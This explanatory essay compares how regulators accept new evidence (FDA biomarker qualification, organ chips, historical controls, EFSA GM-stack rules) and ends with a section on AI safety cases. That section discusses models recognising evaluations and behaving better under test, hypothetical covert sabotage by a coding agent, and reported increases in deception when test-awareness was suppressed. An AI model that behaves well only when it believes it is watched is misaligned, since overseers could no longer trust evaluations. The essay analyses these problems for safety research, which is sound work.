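The FDA's Biomarker Qualification Program began in 2007 with the kidney project. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gave it three formal steps. The developer first sends a letter of intent proposing a biomarker and a context of use. If the FDA accepts the letter, the developer writes a qualification plan describing how it will collect the evidence. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer carries it out and submits a full qualification package.

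Collins and colleagues, who work for the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, went through the FDA's public database. By 1 July 2025 the agency had accepted 61 projects into the program, and eight had reached qualification. The most recent of those eight dated from 2018. About half of the 61 had not got past the letter of intent. The times were long:

| Step | FDA's target | Median time | Projects with dates |
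| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA reviews the letter of intent | 3 months | 6 months | 43 |
| Developer prepares the plan | none | 32 months | 16 |
| FDA reviews the plan | 6 months | 14 months | 13 |
| FDA reviews the full package | 10 months | no dates in database | – |

Two of these figures differ between sources. *The Biomarker Qualification Program*, a summary by the same organisation, Friends of Cancer Research, gives 31 months for preparing a plan, but the study itself gives 32 in both its abstract and its results, so 32 is the better figure. Collins and colleagues describe a 14-month review as seven months over target, which implies a target of seven months, but AgencyIQ and a separate study of FDA review times both give six months.

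The medians cover different sets of projects, so they can't strictly be added, but together they suggest that it takes more than four years for a developer to get a plan accepted. That is probably an underestimate, because the 32 months come only from projects that submitted a plan and exclude those still working on one after five years. Letters submitted since the FDA published its targets in November 2020 have taken a median of 13.4 months to review (12 projects), up from 5.1 months before.

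The FDA (2026) reported 11 qualified biomarkers as of 1 January 2026, three more than the eight Collins and colleagues counted. The difference is the three biomarkers the agency qualified in 2025, all in November and December, after Collins and colleagues had stopped counting. The total was still 11 on 31 July 2026, according to *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Singh Deo, 2026), an AI-assisted trade report.

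One of the three is glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH), a marker of liver injury. The standard blood marker, ALT, comes from muscle as well as the liver, so a patient with muscular dystrophy can have high ALT and a healthy liver. GLDH comes mostly from the liver. The FDA announced that it had qualified GLDH for use with ALT and the other standard markers, particularly in people with muscle injury. Its *Qualification Determination Letter* adds that nobody has studied GLDH in patients who already had liver disease. As with the rat kidney markers, the FDA accepted a new measurement to help with a specific weakness of the old ones, which remain in use.

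The second is AIM-NASH, an AI tool that helps pathologists score fat, inflammation and scarring in liver biopsies. pharmaphorum's *FDA backs first AI tool for use in trials, targeting MASH* notes that any company developing a drug for the liver disease MASH can now use it. Its developer, PathAI, began the process more than five years earlier. The third is a measure of bone density.

Only four of the 61 projects had left the program by July 2025, and most of the others were still in progress, so the eight qualifications don't imply that 87% of projects fail. Other programs have also produced few qualifications. *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the FDA's program for measures of how patients feel and function, seven of 86 had qualified by October 2024. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development*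 counts 77 biomarker procedures in Europe between 2008 and 2020, nine of which ended in a qualification opinion. Some of those procedures were only requests for advice, so nine out of 77 isn't a success rate either.

Part of the delay comes from the FDA, which collects dedicated user fees for drug applications but not for this work. Michael Montalto, formerly of PathAI, blamed "long gaps in time" between stages and said his team had not really understood what the agency would accept as validation. But the longest step in the table is the developer's. Whoever pays for the evidence has to make it public, and competitors can then use the biomarker without paying. A company therefore has good reason to wait for someone else to go first, which is presumably why consortia have brought several of the successful projects.

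Regulators can also support a promising biomarker without qualifying it, but this has its own risks. In 2016 the EMA issued a letter of support for a set of liver injury markers to encourage further research. According to *Diagnostic Biomarkers in Liver Injury by Drugs, Herbs, and Alcohol*, the agency withdrew the letter in April 2019 because of misconduct at one of the research centres involved. A full qualification package might not have exposed the misconduct, but it would have given reviewers more data to check and results from more laboratories to compare.

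### What the count leaves out

Defenders of the FDA can reply, largely correctly, that the number of qualifications is a poor measure of how open the agency is to new biomarkers, since most are accepted through individual applications. *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (Friends of Cancer Research, 2026), which is very critical of the program, says that many biomarkers gain acceptance this way. The FDA also keeps a list of the surrogate endpoints (biomarkers that stand in for a clinical result) that have supported drug approvals. In September 2026 it launched a database of new approach methodologies, with 25 examples drawn from its published reviews.

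However, acceptance within one application is less useful to everyone else, because some of the evidence may stay confidential and the next review team can reach a different conclusion. The FDA warns users of its new database that an example from a past review does not amount to general approval of the method, according to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026). If a drug fails for reasons unrelated to the biomarker, the biomarker data may never become public.

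Companies complain that review teams are inconsistent. In Duke-Margolis' *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review*, a policy paper that collects views from both sides, regulators dispute this, saying that two teams may reach different answers because the diseases, drugs or stakes differ. That is a fair point, because regulators judge evidence by its context of use. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a difference is justified unless the agency explains its reasons.

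Even after a biomarker is qualified, companies are unsure whether review teams will rely on it without asking for further evidence, according to Friends of Cancer Research. Its working group included people from Amgen, Genentech and PathAI, who would benefit from a faster process, so the group has an interest in finding fault with the current one. Still, if the complaint is accurate, a company could spend five years on qualification and then have to argue part of its case again.

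Nobody seems to have counted how many biomarkers the FDA has accepted or rejected within applications, so the overall acceptance rate is unknown. The qualification figures support a narrower conclusion, that new measurements rarely become something any company can rely on and that the process is slow.

### The liver chip

In December 2022, Congress changed the law on the evidence a company needs before it first tests a drug in people. Part of the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, known as the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, recognises cell tests, organ chips and computer models as possible sources of that evidence, alongside animal studies. The FDA's regulations continued to refer to animal tests, and in April 2025 members of Congress introduced another bill to make the agency update them, according to Random Lengths News' *Rep. Barragán Applauds FDA Action Advancing Non-Animal Testing Methods*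 (2026).

The agency issued a rule on 21 September 2026 that replaces the term "animal" studies with "nonclinical" studies. The FDA (2026) states that the rule does not prohibit animal studies or change the standard of evidence. Comments are open until 7 December, and the rule takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections and withdraws it. The law and the rule allow a company to submit organ chip data, but reviewers still have to decide whether the data are credible.

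In 2020 the FDA set up a separate pilot program, ISTAND, for tools that are neither biomarkers nor patient measures. Two FDA officials, Buckman-Garner and Thanh Hai, explain in *FDA Advances Drug Development Innovation by Establishing ISTAND as Permanent Qualification Program* that the agency made the pilot permanent because of its "high number of acceptances", which was eight. But acceptance means only that the FDA agreed to work on a submission. By 31 July 2026 ISTAND had 27 projects in development and had not qualified any tool.

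The best-known candidate is the Liver-Chip, made by the Boston company Emulate. It holds four types of human liver cell, which researchers check for signs of drug damage. The FDA (2024) announced on 24 September 2024 that it had accepted the chip's letter of intent, the first it had accepted for an organ chip.

Emulate asked the FDA to accept the chip for comparing similar drugs, not as a general test for liver toxicity. Lorna Ewart, Emulate's chief scientific officer, describes the proposed use in The Scientist's *Organ-Chips Accelerate Smarter Drug Decisions*. If a company's first drug injured patients' livers, the company would test it on the chip alongside a similar molecule that its chemists hope is safer, then report whether the new one seems to carry a lower, similar or greater risk. This is much easier than determining whether a drug is safe for the liver, because the older drug's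 effects in people are already known and can be used for comparison, and any error that affects both drugs equally will partly cancel out.

The published performance figures measure how well the chip separates toxic drugs from harmless ones. A chip that does this well may still have trouble ranking two similar drugs. Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that Emulate's study of 27 drugs found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 100%. If all 27 drugs count towards both figures, the chip either detected 13 of 15 toxic drugs and cleared all 12 harmless ones, or detected 20 of 23 and cleared all four. By the method used earlier for small samples, the lower bound on the specificity would be about 78% in the first case and 47% in the second.

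In September 2026 Emulate announced that it had submitted its full qualification package. The company says the data show reproducible results in three independent laboratories with liver cells from three donors, consistent results in studies months apart, and a consistent ability to distinguish similar compounds with different effects on the liver. These are the right things to test, and the last closely matches the proposed use. But the announcement, also carried in Medical Design & Development's *Emulate Advances Human Liver-Chip as Drug Development Tool* (2026), contains no figures for how well the laboratories agreed. Three donors is also a small number, because some drugs injure the livers of only a few unusually susceptible people.

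The FDA had not announced a decision by 12 October 2026, when Nexithon Technologies described the qualification as still pending. If the agency meets its ten-month target for full packages, an answer should come around July 2027. The equivalent step took an average of 12.5 months in the program Yang and colleagues studied, so later in 2027 may be more realistic. The Liver-Chip has still moved quickly for these programs, going from an accepted letter to a full package in two years, while the median biomarker project took longer than that just to write its plan.

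If the FDA qualifies the chip, it may have only a modest effect on animal testing at first. Emulate proposed it only for small-molecule drugs that resemble a drug already known to harm the liver. That excludes antibodies, which are large molecules, although Nexithon Technologies presents the chip as a way to replace the 144 primates that a typical antibody drug program uses, which cost up to $50,000 each.

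### When a plausible measure misleads

Regulators have good reason to be slow to accept measures that stand in for the outcome they care about. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these irregular heartbeats, so doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs actually prevented deaths.

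The investigators first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the irregular beats. Only patients for whom it worked entered the main comparison, in which chance decided who stayed on the drug and who received a placebo. So by the intermediate measure, the treatment had already succeeded in everyone. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989, because too many patients on the drugs were dying. Their 1991 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* gives the final figures, after an average of ten months:

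| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs caused roughly five extra deaths for every 100 patients. The heart monitors counted irregular beats correctly, patients with more of these beats had a higher risk of death, and the drugs reduced the number of beats. The mistake was to assume that reducing the beats would reduce the risk. The beats were probably in part a sign of a damaged heart and not the cause of death, and the drugs could also trigger fatal rhythms that the count of irregular beats did not capture.

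Researchers need more than a correlation to justify using a marker in place of an outcome. They also have to show that when a treatment changes the marker, the outcome changes with it, which normally requires trials that measured both. The more kinds of treatment those trials cover, the safer it is to rely on the marker for a new kind.

This makes some of the delays in the qualification program look more reasonable. Only five of the 61 projects that Collins and colleagues studied involved surrogate endpoints, and none of the five had qualified by July 2025. The four with dates took a median of 47 months to prepare a plan. Collins and colleagues say this suggests the program may not suit such markers, and they recommend funding and more contact with FDA experts. Both would probably help, but given what happened in CAST, a surrogate endpoint ought to take longer to qualify than a marker that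 only supplements existing tests.

The first one to be qualified was bone density. On 19 December 2025, the FDA (2025) qualified the change in a woman's hip bone density over 24 months as a substitute for counting fractures. It applies only to phase 3 trials of osteoporosis drugs in women past menopause who are at risk of fracture. Companies previously needed large trials lasting two to five years, because most women in a trial don't break a bone in any given year. Those older trials also gave researchers data on how treatments affected both the marker and the outcome, which heart doctors lacked before CAST.

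Even so, a drug that works in a new way could break the link between bone density and fractures. In a trial that Riggs and colleagues published in 1990, fluoride raised bone density in the spine by about a third, but the women who took it had more fractures outside the spine than those on placebo. A company running an osteoporosis trial may now measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures, so if a new drug made bones denser but more brittle, the trial might not reveal it. Kidney and liver markers carry less of this risk because companies have to read them alongside the standard tests.

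## How much do precedent and committee experience count?

Members of a safety committee have learned things from many earlier dossiers that aren't in any test protocol, such as which odd results came from laboratory mistakes and which changes never led to harm. They have no such experience with a new method, so they may make better decisions with an old test than with a new one that is more accurate on paper.

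### What experience adds to a rat study

In the invented feeding study, suppose 3 of the 10 high-dose males have small patches of inflammation in the liver and none of the 10 control males do. The ingredient could be the cause, but the laboratory has records of 20 earlier studies in which between 0 and 4 of every 10 untreated males had the same patches. Three is within that range, so the committee would probably not worry about it unless other findings also suggested harm to the liver.

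Toxicologists call these records historical control data. *Historical control data for the interpretation of ecotoxicity data* explains that toxicologists assume past animals are a good guide to new ones kept under the same conditions. They also use the records to check the current control group. Unusually healthy control rats can make a harmless ingredient look harmful, and unusually sick ones can hide a real effect. *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints* describes limits calculated from past controls as a warning signal for both errors.

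Experienced assessors also know about artefacts. *Hurdles and signposts on the road to virtual control groups* gives the example of anaesthesia, which can affect the levels of electrolytes (salts such as sodium and potassium) measured in rats. If a laboratory changes its anaesthetic, its new results may differ from its old ones for reasons unrelated to the chemical being tested. Committees have already decided that some real effects in animals don't matter for people, such as the rodent liver tumours that EPA discounted when it assessed p-dichlorobenzene.

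This knowledge can let a committee make fewer mistakes with a less accurate test. Suppose the old test is wrong about 25 of 100 chemicals, but the committee recognises 15 of the errors because it has seen them before. The committee then misjudges 10 chemicals. If a new test is wrong about only 15 chemicals but the committee can't recognise any of the errors, it misjudges all 15. The example assumes that members never reject a correct result, which is hard to check and probably untrue.

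Committees have little precedent or experience to draw on when they judge gene data. Most pathways have no thresholds like the ones Frank Sistare's group set for a single receptor, so an assessor who sees 300 changed genes can't tell whether that is normal for that strain of rat in that laboratory.

### What regulators say, and what others say about them

Many accounts of why regulators decline new methods come from people who want them to accept more, but Health Canada has given its own. *Evaluation of the Use of Toxicogenomics in Risk Assessment at Health Canada* (Cheung, Jones-McLean and colleagues, 2019), written by 22 authors from across the Canadian health authorities, reports that some of the department's bureaus had used toxicogenomic data, mainly to support an explanation of how a chemical causes harm. The bureaus judged such data by weight of evidence, considering their quality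 and relevance alongside other evidence. The authors thought most toxicogenomic data were not yet well enough established to support decisions.

Individual assessors seem to know less about the subject. *Barriers to the use of toxicogenomics data in human health risk assessment* (2017) reports an online survey that recruited 29 Canadian risk assessors in two months. Of those who answered, 85% had never or rarely used toxicogenomic data, and 68% were at best slightly familiar with the concept. Their main complaint was a lack of guidelines for interpreting the data, judging its quality and using it in an assessment. The sample is small, and familiarity may have been even lower across the profession because people interested in the topic are more likely to reply. It's also unclear whether unfamiliarity led to the lack of use or resulted from it, since assessors have little reason to learn about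 data they never receive.

Regulators in Europe have similar concerns. Officials from the German, French and EU food safety authorities and the US EPA joined academics and company scientists in writing Schmeisser, Miccoli and colleagues' *New approach methodologies in human regulatory toxicology*, after a workshop in Berlin in 2021. They want to move away from animal tests, which they consider too slow and expensive for the number of chemicals on the market, but they also say that the animal-based approach has "served us well". In a separate account of the same project, Miccoli, Marx-Stoelting and Braeuning (2022), in *The use of NAMs and omics data in risk assessment*, give four reasons for slow acceptance:

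- New methods struggle with complex harms, such as those from repeated doses.
- It is hard to say what counts as an adverse effect in a test without a whole animal.
- Some people doubt that the new methods protect the public as well.
- There is no internationally agreed guidance on interpreting the results.

*Methods2AOP* describes an April 2024 workshop where regulators and other government staff discussed what would make acceptance easier. One suggestion was to publish each test method's validation status and explicitly link the method to the step in the biological pathway that it measures.

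People outside the regulatory agencies put more emphasis on regulators' attitudes. In *Testing Chemical Safety*, Burden, Sewell and Chapman (2015) write that regulators can be reluctant to embrace new technologies and see traditional methods as less "risky". They work for NC3Rs, a British organisation that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, and they cite no survey of regulators to support this claim. In *Balancing chemical safety and animal welfare considerations*, Čavoški, Holden and colleagues (2025) ran a small anonymous survey of animal welfare and environmental groups and analysed 60 of their public statements. The two kinds of group disagree about whether animals are a good substitute for people, but every respondent agreed that EU chemicals law is poorly adapted to new methods. Respondents also blamed hesitant regulators.

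The British evidence mixes the two kinds of testimony. Carramusa and colleagues, who reported regulators' lack of confidence, interviewed various kinds of stakeholders. UK FSA COT does not identify who said at the 2021 workshop that regulators see a lot of uncertainty in omics data, so the speaker could have been a regulator or a scientist frustrated with regulators.

The two explanations are compatible. Without guidance on how to interpret gene data, a careful official will hesitate to rely on them, and a company is likely to see that hesitation as conservatism. But the explanations suggest different remedies. Guidelines and case studies should help if the officials are right about their own reasons, but will help much less if the main obstacle is fear of the unfamiliar.

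### A measurement that wasn't on the list

Public records of a European committee weighing omics data in a specific dossier are hard to find. A recent case from EFSA's GMO panel involved ordinary chemical measurements instead, but the panel's earlier experience clearly affected what it asked for.

Seed companies often cross GM plants to combine their traits. Regulators call the result a stack, and each insertion of DNA in it an event. The maize DP202216 × NK603 × DAS-40278-9 is a stack of three events. One makes the plant produce more of a regulatory protein that maize already has, which is intended to increase yield. Based on what it knew about the single events, the panel suspected that two of them might interact, so it asked for extra measurements of nitrite and nitrate, which are not on the mandatory list for maize (Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues, 2026, *Considerations on the risk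 assessment of genetically modified plants containing transformation events*). The panel found no sign of an interaction.

Critics of the fixed list worry about changes in substances that nobody measures. In this case the panel went beyond the list without profiling, because its members had a specific reason to look at two substances and would have known how to interpret a high reading. The weakness of this approach is that a committee can only ask about interactions that one of its members has thought of.

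### Who benefits from waiting?

Officials have a reason to fear approving a harmful product more than delaying a good one, because the victims of a harmful product may appear in the newspapers, while few people learn that a delayed one would have helped them. Some indirect evidence suggests that this affects attitudes to new methods. In an earlier study, policy makers told Čavoški and colleagues' research team that they worried about opposing campaigners, some of whom wanted a wider ban on animal tests while others warned that safety would suffer.

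But if officials were cautious only because they feared blame, they would be wary mainly of new data that clear a product, and would readily use gene data that suggest a lower safe dose. Companies seem to have expected something like this. In interviews from around 2005 for *Ushering in the New Toxicology*, several respondents said that industry would be reluctant to produce toxicogenomic data without some protection from premature regulatory use. The interviews are evidence only of what respondents thought companies feared. EPA has since used gene data both to help set a dose and to set aside evidence of tumours, so fear of blame doesn't explain its behaviour very well.

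There is better evidence that applicants avoid going first. At a workshop in Montreal in May 2017, which *3S* summarises, participants said a main reason companies don't submit gene activity data is uncertainty about how regulators would interpret it. *Biology-Inspired Microphysiological Systems to Advance Patient Benefit and Animal Welfare* describes the same problem with organ chips. Companies said they were waiting for regulators to announce that they accept chip data, or at least say what they would need. Regulators replied that applicants had sent the FDA and the EMA little or none, so reviewers couldn't build up experience. The complaint is fairly credible because it has come up in two industries over about fifteen years and both sides describe the same behaviour.

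Companies that sell worldwide have an extra reason for caution. Burden and colleagues note that a company will often run an animal study because one country requires it, even if the others don't. Companies that sell the method itself, such as Emulate or PathAI, have different incentives because they can expect to profit from paying for qualification.

A shortage of specialists also slows regulators down. Stuart Creton told the Committee on Toxicity's workshop that his team at Food Standards Australia New Zealand had limited capacity for research on new methods. Health agencies that decide which treatments to pay for report a similar problem with evidence produced by AI. *Recommendations to overcome barriers to the use of artificial intelligence-driven evidence* reports how 77 people in 11 countries, mostly in central and eastern Europe, scored a list of barriers. Decision-makers' lack of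 expertise had the highest average score, 4.03, but the next four barriers scored between 3.85 and 3.90, so the order means little. More than half of the respondents (43) worked for payers or assessment bodies, so the respondents were partly judging their own expertise.

Hiring experts would not remove every obstacle. Health Canada's working group included Carole Yauk, who has done much of the research on deriving safe doses from gene activity, and it still concluded that most toxicogenomic data were not ready to be used in decisions. More specialists would probably review dossiers faster and more fairly, but they would also spot flaws in the data more quickly.

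### When precedent removes a test

Experience can also persuade regulators to ask for less evidence. In July 2026 EFSA's GMO panel published a review of its two decades of assessing stacks. Until now, a company has had to grow each new stack in field trials and compare its composition and growth with those of conventional plants, even if the panel has already assessed every event in it. The comparison is meant to show whether the events interact.

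Casacuberta and colleagues went through all 61 stack applications that the panel had finished assessing by the end of 2025. Sixty included tolerance to a weedkiller and 46 included resistance to insects. In none of the 61 did the comparison reveal an unexpected interaction. The panel concluded that field trials may be unnecessary if every event in a stack meets two conditions:

1. The trait comes from a new protein that the plant makes, and not from some other mechanism such as silencing a gene.
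2. The protein is not a "metabolic modifier", meaning one that redirects or broadly disturbs the plant's own metabolism or hormones.

Companies will still have to discuss possible interactions in detail. EFSA will grant exemptions case by case and can ask for the data anyway.

If the 61 applications were independent, finding no interactions in any of them would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of detectable interactions at about 5%. They aren't really independent, because the same events and traits occur in many stacks. It's also possible either that these events hardly ever interact or that field trials are bad at detecting it when they do. Both explanations support the panel's narrow conclusion that the trials add little, but only the first is reassuring about the crops.

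The second condition also leaves room for judgement. The panel says that enzymes which break down weedkillers, such as PAT, don't count as metabolic modifiers. The enzyme from the BAR gene is of this type, although it also reacts with the plant's own amino acids. These side reactions produce only traces, so the panel's position is defensible, but someone who read "introducing a novel catalytic function" strictly might have decided differently.

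Japan and Canada relaxed such rules before EFSA did. Japan divided stacks into three categories with different data requirements in 2014, and Canada introduced tiers for plants with previously assessed DNA sequences in 2022, according to EFSA's slides for a March 2026 meeting, *Taking stock of ~30 years of experience in risk assessment evaluations* (2026). EFSA gave itself the task, and the panel adopted its text at a meeting on 17–18 June, according to the minutes, EFSA's *179th Panel Plenary meeting* (2026). The document is a "statement", which EFSA's *Risk Assessment of stacks* (2026) describes as shorter and less detailed than a full opinion. The panel still relied on field trials for *Assessment of genetically modified maize Bt11 × MIR162 × MON 89034 × NK603*, which covers a stack of four events, and it found no difference in composition that needed further study for food safety.

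Toxicologists have dropped an animal test in much the same way. Companies used to have to test pesticides on dogs for a year. Researchers compared the results with those of 90-day dog studies and found that the year-long studies added nothing of value to the safety assessment. Burden and colleagues report that many regions, though not all, have removed the requirement.

Past data may soon replace some live animals too. The EMA has drafted an opinion that would qualify "virtual control groups", in which a laboratory compares treated animals with control animals from earlier studies. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the agency took comments until 12 May 2026 and sees this as a first step towards using fewer animals. ERDERA, a European research alliance for rare diseases, says the old data must be carefully selected and comparable. That matters more here than with ordinary historical controls,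 because without live controls a change of anaesthetic could look like an effect of the drug.

The FDA has accepted a comparison of this kind in people. A company tested the epilepsy drug lamotrigine in 223 patients and compared them with control patients from eight earlier trials of other drugs. According to *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making*, FDA staff first checked for differences in design, region and the patients' other medicines. The advisory committee then voted 14 to 0 that the approach was acceptable in this case.

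### Should new methods face a heavier burden of proof?

Precedent and committee experience do count in practice, because a company can submit a standard rat study without defending the method. One good argument for this arrangement is that companies with similar products should face the same test. If one company has to run a 90-day study while its rival can choose its own cell test, the rival may get a harmful product approved because its test was easier to pass.

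Selective reporting is a more serious danger. Suppose a company can choose among five unfamiliar tests, each of which misses a particular harmful chemical 20% of the time, independently of the others. If the company ran all five and submitted only the best result, the chemical would look safe about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Some environmental groups in Čavoški and colleagues' study suspect that the chemical industry promotes new methods to avoid scrutiny, and a required test at least limits the opportunities to do so.

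However, this is an argument for fixing the method in advance, and the method doesn't have to be old. Under OECD Guideline 497, laboratories have almost no choice in how they combine the skin tests, even though the tests are fairly new. The objection still holds for most omics data today, because analysts can process them in so many ways.

Advocates of new methods answer that regulators never hold old ones to the same standard. For example, EU law requires companies to submit historical control data for pesticides, but Coja, Adriaanse and colleagues (2025), in *Use and reporting of historical control data for regulatory studies*, write that there is no harmonised way to collect, use or interpret them. Chiusolo (2026), in *EFSA New Methodology on Historical Control Data and Implementation Activities*, warns that this can lead to inconsistencies. Laboratories also have to calculate limits from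 past controls, but according to *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints*, most guidelines give no reproducible method for doing so.

A common shortcut is to call a result normal if it lies between the lowest and highest past control values. If the laboratory has *n* earlier control groups and nothing has changed, a new control group has a chance of about 2/(*n* + 1) of falling outside that range. That is roughly 10% with 20 earlier groups and 2% with 100. So if two laboratories got the same result from the same chemical, the one with the longer history would be more likely to call it normal. A committee would surely object if a company proposed a gene test whose threshold depended on how long the laboratory had been operating.

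Regulators have begun to deal with this. EFSA's *Preparatory work on how to report, use and interpret historical control data* describes a 2022 workshop whose participants wanted clear criteria that the data must meet before anyone uses them to interpret a study. EFSA's pesticide panel then published a stepwise quantitative framework in 2025. The framework is welcome, but toxicologists had already been using the data for decades.

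Decades of use provide some validation for the old tests, as their defenders can argue, and Schmeisser and colleagues credit the animal-based system with a high level of health protection overall. But the strength of that validation depends on what committees could have learned from their mistakes. They find out quickly whether a liver change also occurs in untreated rats, because the next study will show it. They rarely find out whether a food additive they approved has slightly raised the rate of a common disease, because nobody can trace the cases back to it. Long experience therefore makes a committee more reliable at judging what is normal in a rat than at judging whether the rat test protects people.

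Agencies could still learn more from the dossiers they already have. The reviews of the one-year dog study and of GM stacks used only existing results to assess what a required test had added. They could show only that a test was redundant. Finding out what a test has missed is harder because it requires data on people, which agencies rarely have.

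## How is interpretability used in AI safety cases now?

AI developers increasingly report what they find inside their models alongside ordinary test results. They use these findings mainly to check whether a good test result can be trusted and to explain bad behaviour. OpenAI also uses internal signals to monitor models while they run. But no developer is known to have released or withheld a model mainly because of interpretability evidence.

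### From evidence to claim

A safety case has three parts. The claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. The evidence is whatever the developer has measured or observed, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent write code for its engineers:

- Claim: the agent will not secretly put security flaws into the company's software.
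- Argument: an agent inclined to do this would do it at least occasionally in realistic coding tasks, and reviewers would notice.
- Evidence: reviewers found no deliberate flaws in 1,000 test tasks.

The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that uses test results to support the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument linking the two. Without the argument, a reviewer can't tell what the developer has assumed. In the coding example, the assumption is that the agent behaves in tests as it would at work.

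*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases for decisions about developing and deploying the most capable models. How much they help is less clear. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends them but acknowledges critics who find no robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation. It also warns that a safety case can become mere paperwork, a danger that a British review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

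### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a rat in a feeding study, a language model might detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Test tasks often contain clues, such as invented company names or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. Researchers call a model's ability to pick up on these clues evaluation awareness.

If the 1,000 coding tasks were a fair sample of real work, finding no flaws would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of sabotage at about 0.3%. But if the agent recognised 900 of the tasks as tests and would behave well whenever it recognised a test, only the other 100 would provide evidence about its behaviour at work, and the bound would rise to about 3%. If it recognised all of them, the result would provide no evidence about what it does when it believes the work is real, and running another 1,000 similar tasks wouldn't help.

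Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can search it for remarks about being tested. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that this misses any reasoning that never appears in the text, and that Anthropic's system card, the document describing the model and its safety tests, underestimates evaluation awareness. It also says that the AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they judge, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic has tested for one form of this problem, favouritism. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written a transcript. That is reassuring about favouritism, but two models can have the same blind spot without favouring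 each other.

Tests can also fail for simpler reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed during internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. The company could fix much of the problem without looking inside the model, so a gap in behavioural testing isn't always a reason to turn to interpretability.

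### Ways of looking inside

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how they affect the output.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Researchers might collect activations from honest and deceptive answers, then find weights **w** and a constant *b* such that the score **w**·**a** + *b* is high when the activations **a** come from a deceptive answer. A probe could support the claim that a monitor will catch deception during use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, urges caution about what the presence of information in a network proves. For example, a probe may detect that a conversation is about lying when the model is being honest.

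Learned feature dictionaries don't start with a chosen property. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of simpler patterns:

**a** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ

Each **d** is a pattern, or feature, and each *f* is its strength. The dictionary may contain very many features, but only a few are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Comparing a model's features before and after a stage of training could support the claim that the training did not introduce a particular worrying tendency. A probe resembles targeted analysis in omics, though interpretability researchers don't usually put it this way. A feature dictionary is closer to untargeted analysis, which also produces many signals that someone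 has to interpret.

Circuit tracing follows how features influence one another between the prompt and the answer. In 2025, Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced a path through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. In a safety case, a developer might use the method to argue that a model's refusal of a dangerous request depends on features that represent the danger, not on one trigger word that a user could avoid.

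Researchers can also change a model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction **v** to the activations **a**, giving **a** + α**v**. A positive α strengthens whatever **v** represents, and a negative α suppresses it. Steering gives better evidence of cause than a probe reading does, and it could support the claim that a model's good behaviour does not depend on recognising a test.

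Other methods translate activations into words. Barez and colleagues cover several, including LatentQA, in which researchers train a language model to answer questions about activations. If the translations are accurate, they could support the claim that a model isn't pursuing a plan it leaves out of its written reasoning.

Barez and colleagues see a case for methods that examine a model's internals, because safety training and adversarial testing can miss a model that behaves well only so it can pursue other goals later. But they say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods can deal with such failures.

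### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic has published the clearest examples of interpretability in safety assessments. Its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers found that internal features related to fake or suspicious content had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved more in some tests. Anthropic still judged it better aligned than earlier models and released it.

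Anthropic also investigated evaluation awareness for Claude Opus 4.5. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a whole section on suppressing internal representations of being tested. Researchers applied the method to automated audits, tests of deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and a test of biological knowledge. Using it on the biology test could help show whether a model hides what it can do when it recognises a test.

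If suppressing a model's representation of being tested makes it behave worse, some of its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. But the researchers may also have suppressed something else, such as a general suspicion of odd requests, which would be useful in real work too. If the behaviour stays the same, either recognition didn't matter or the intervention failed to suppress it.

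The same kind of test reportedly gave a worse result for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in any earlier Claude model when researchers suppressed the model's representation of being tested. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model anyway. This is the closest thing to a public example of evidence from a model's internals counting against a release. Anthropic may have judged that other evidence outweighed the result, but an outsider can't tell how bad the result would have had to be to change the decision.

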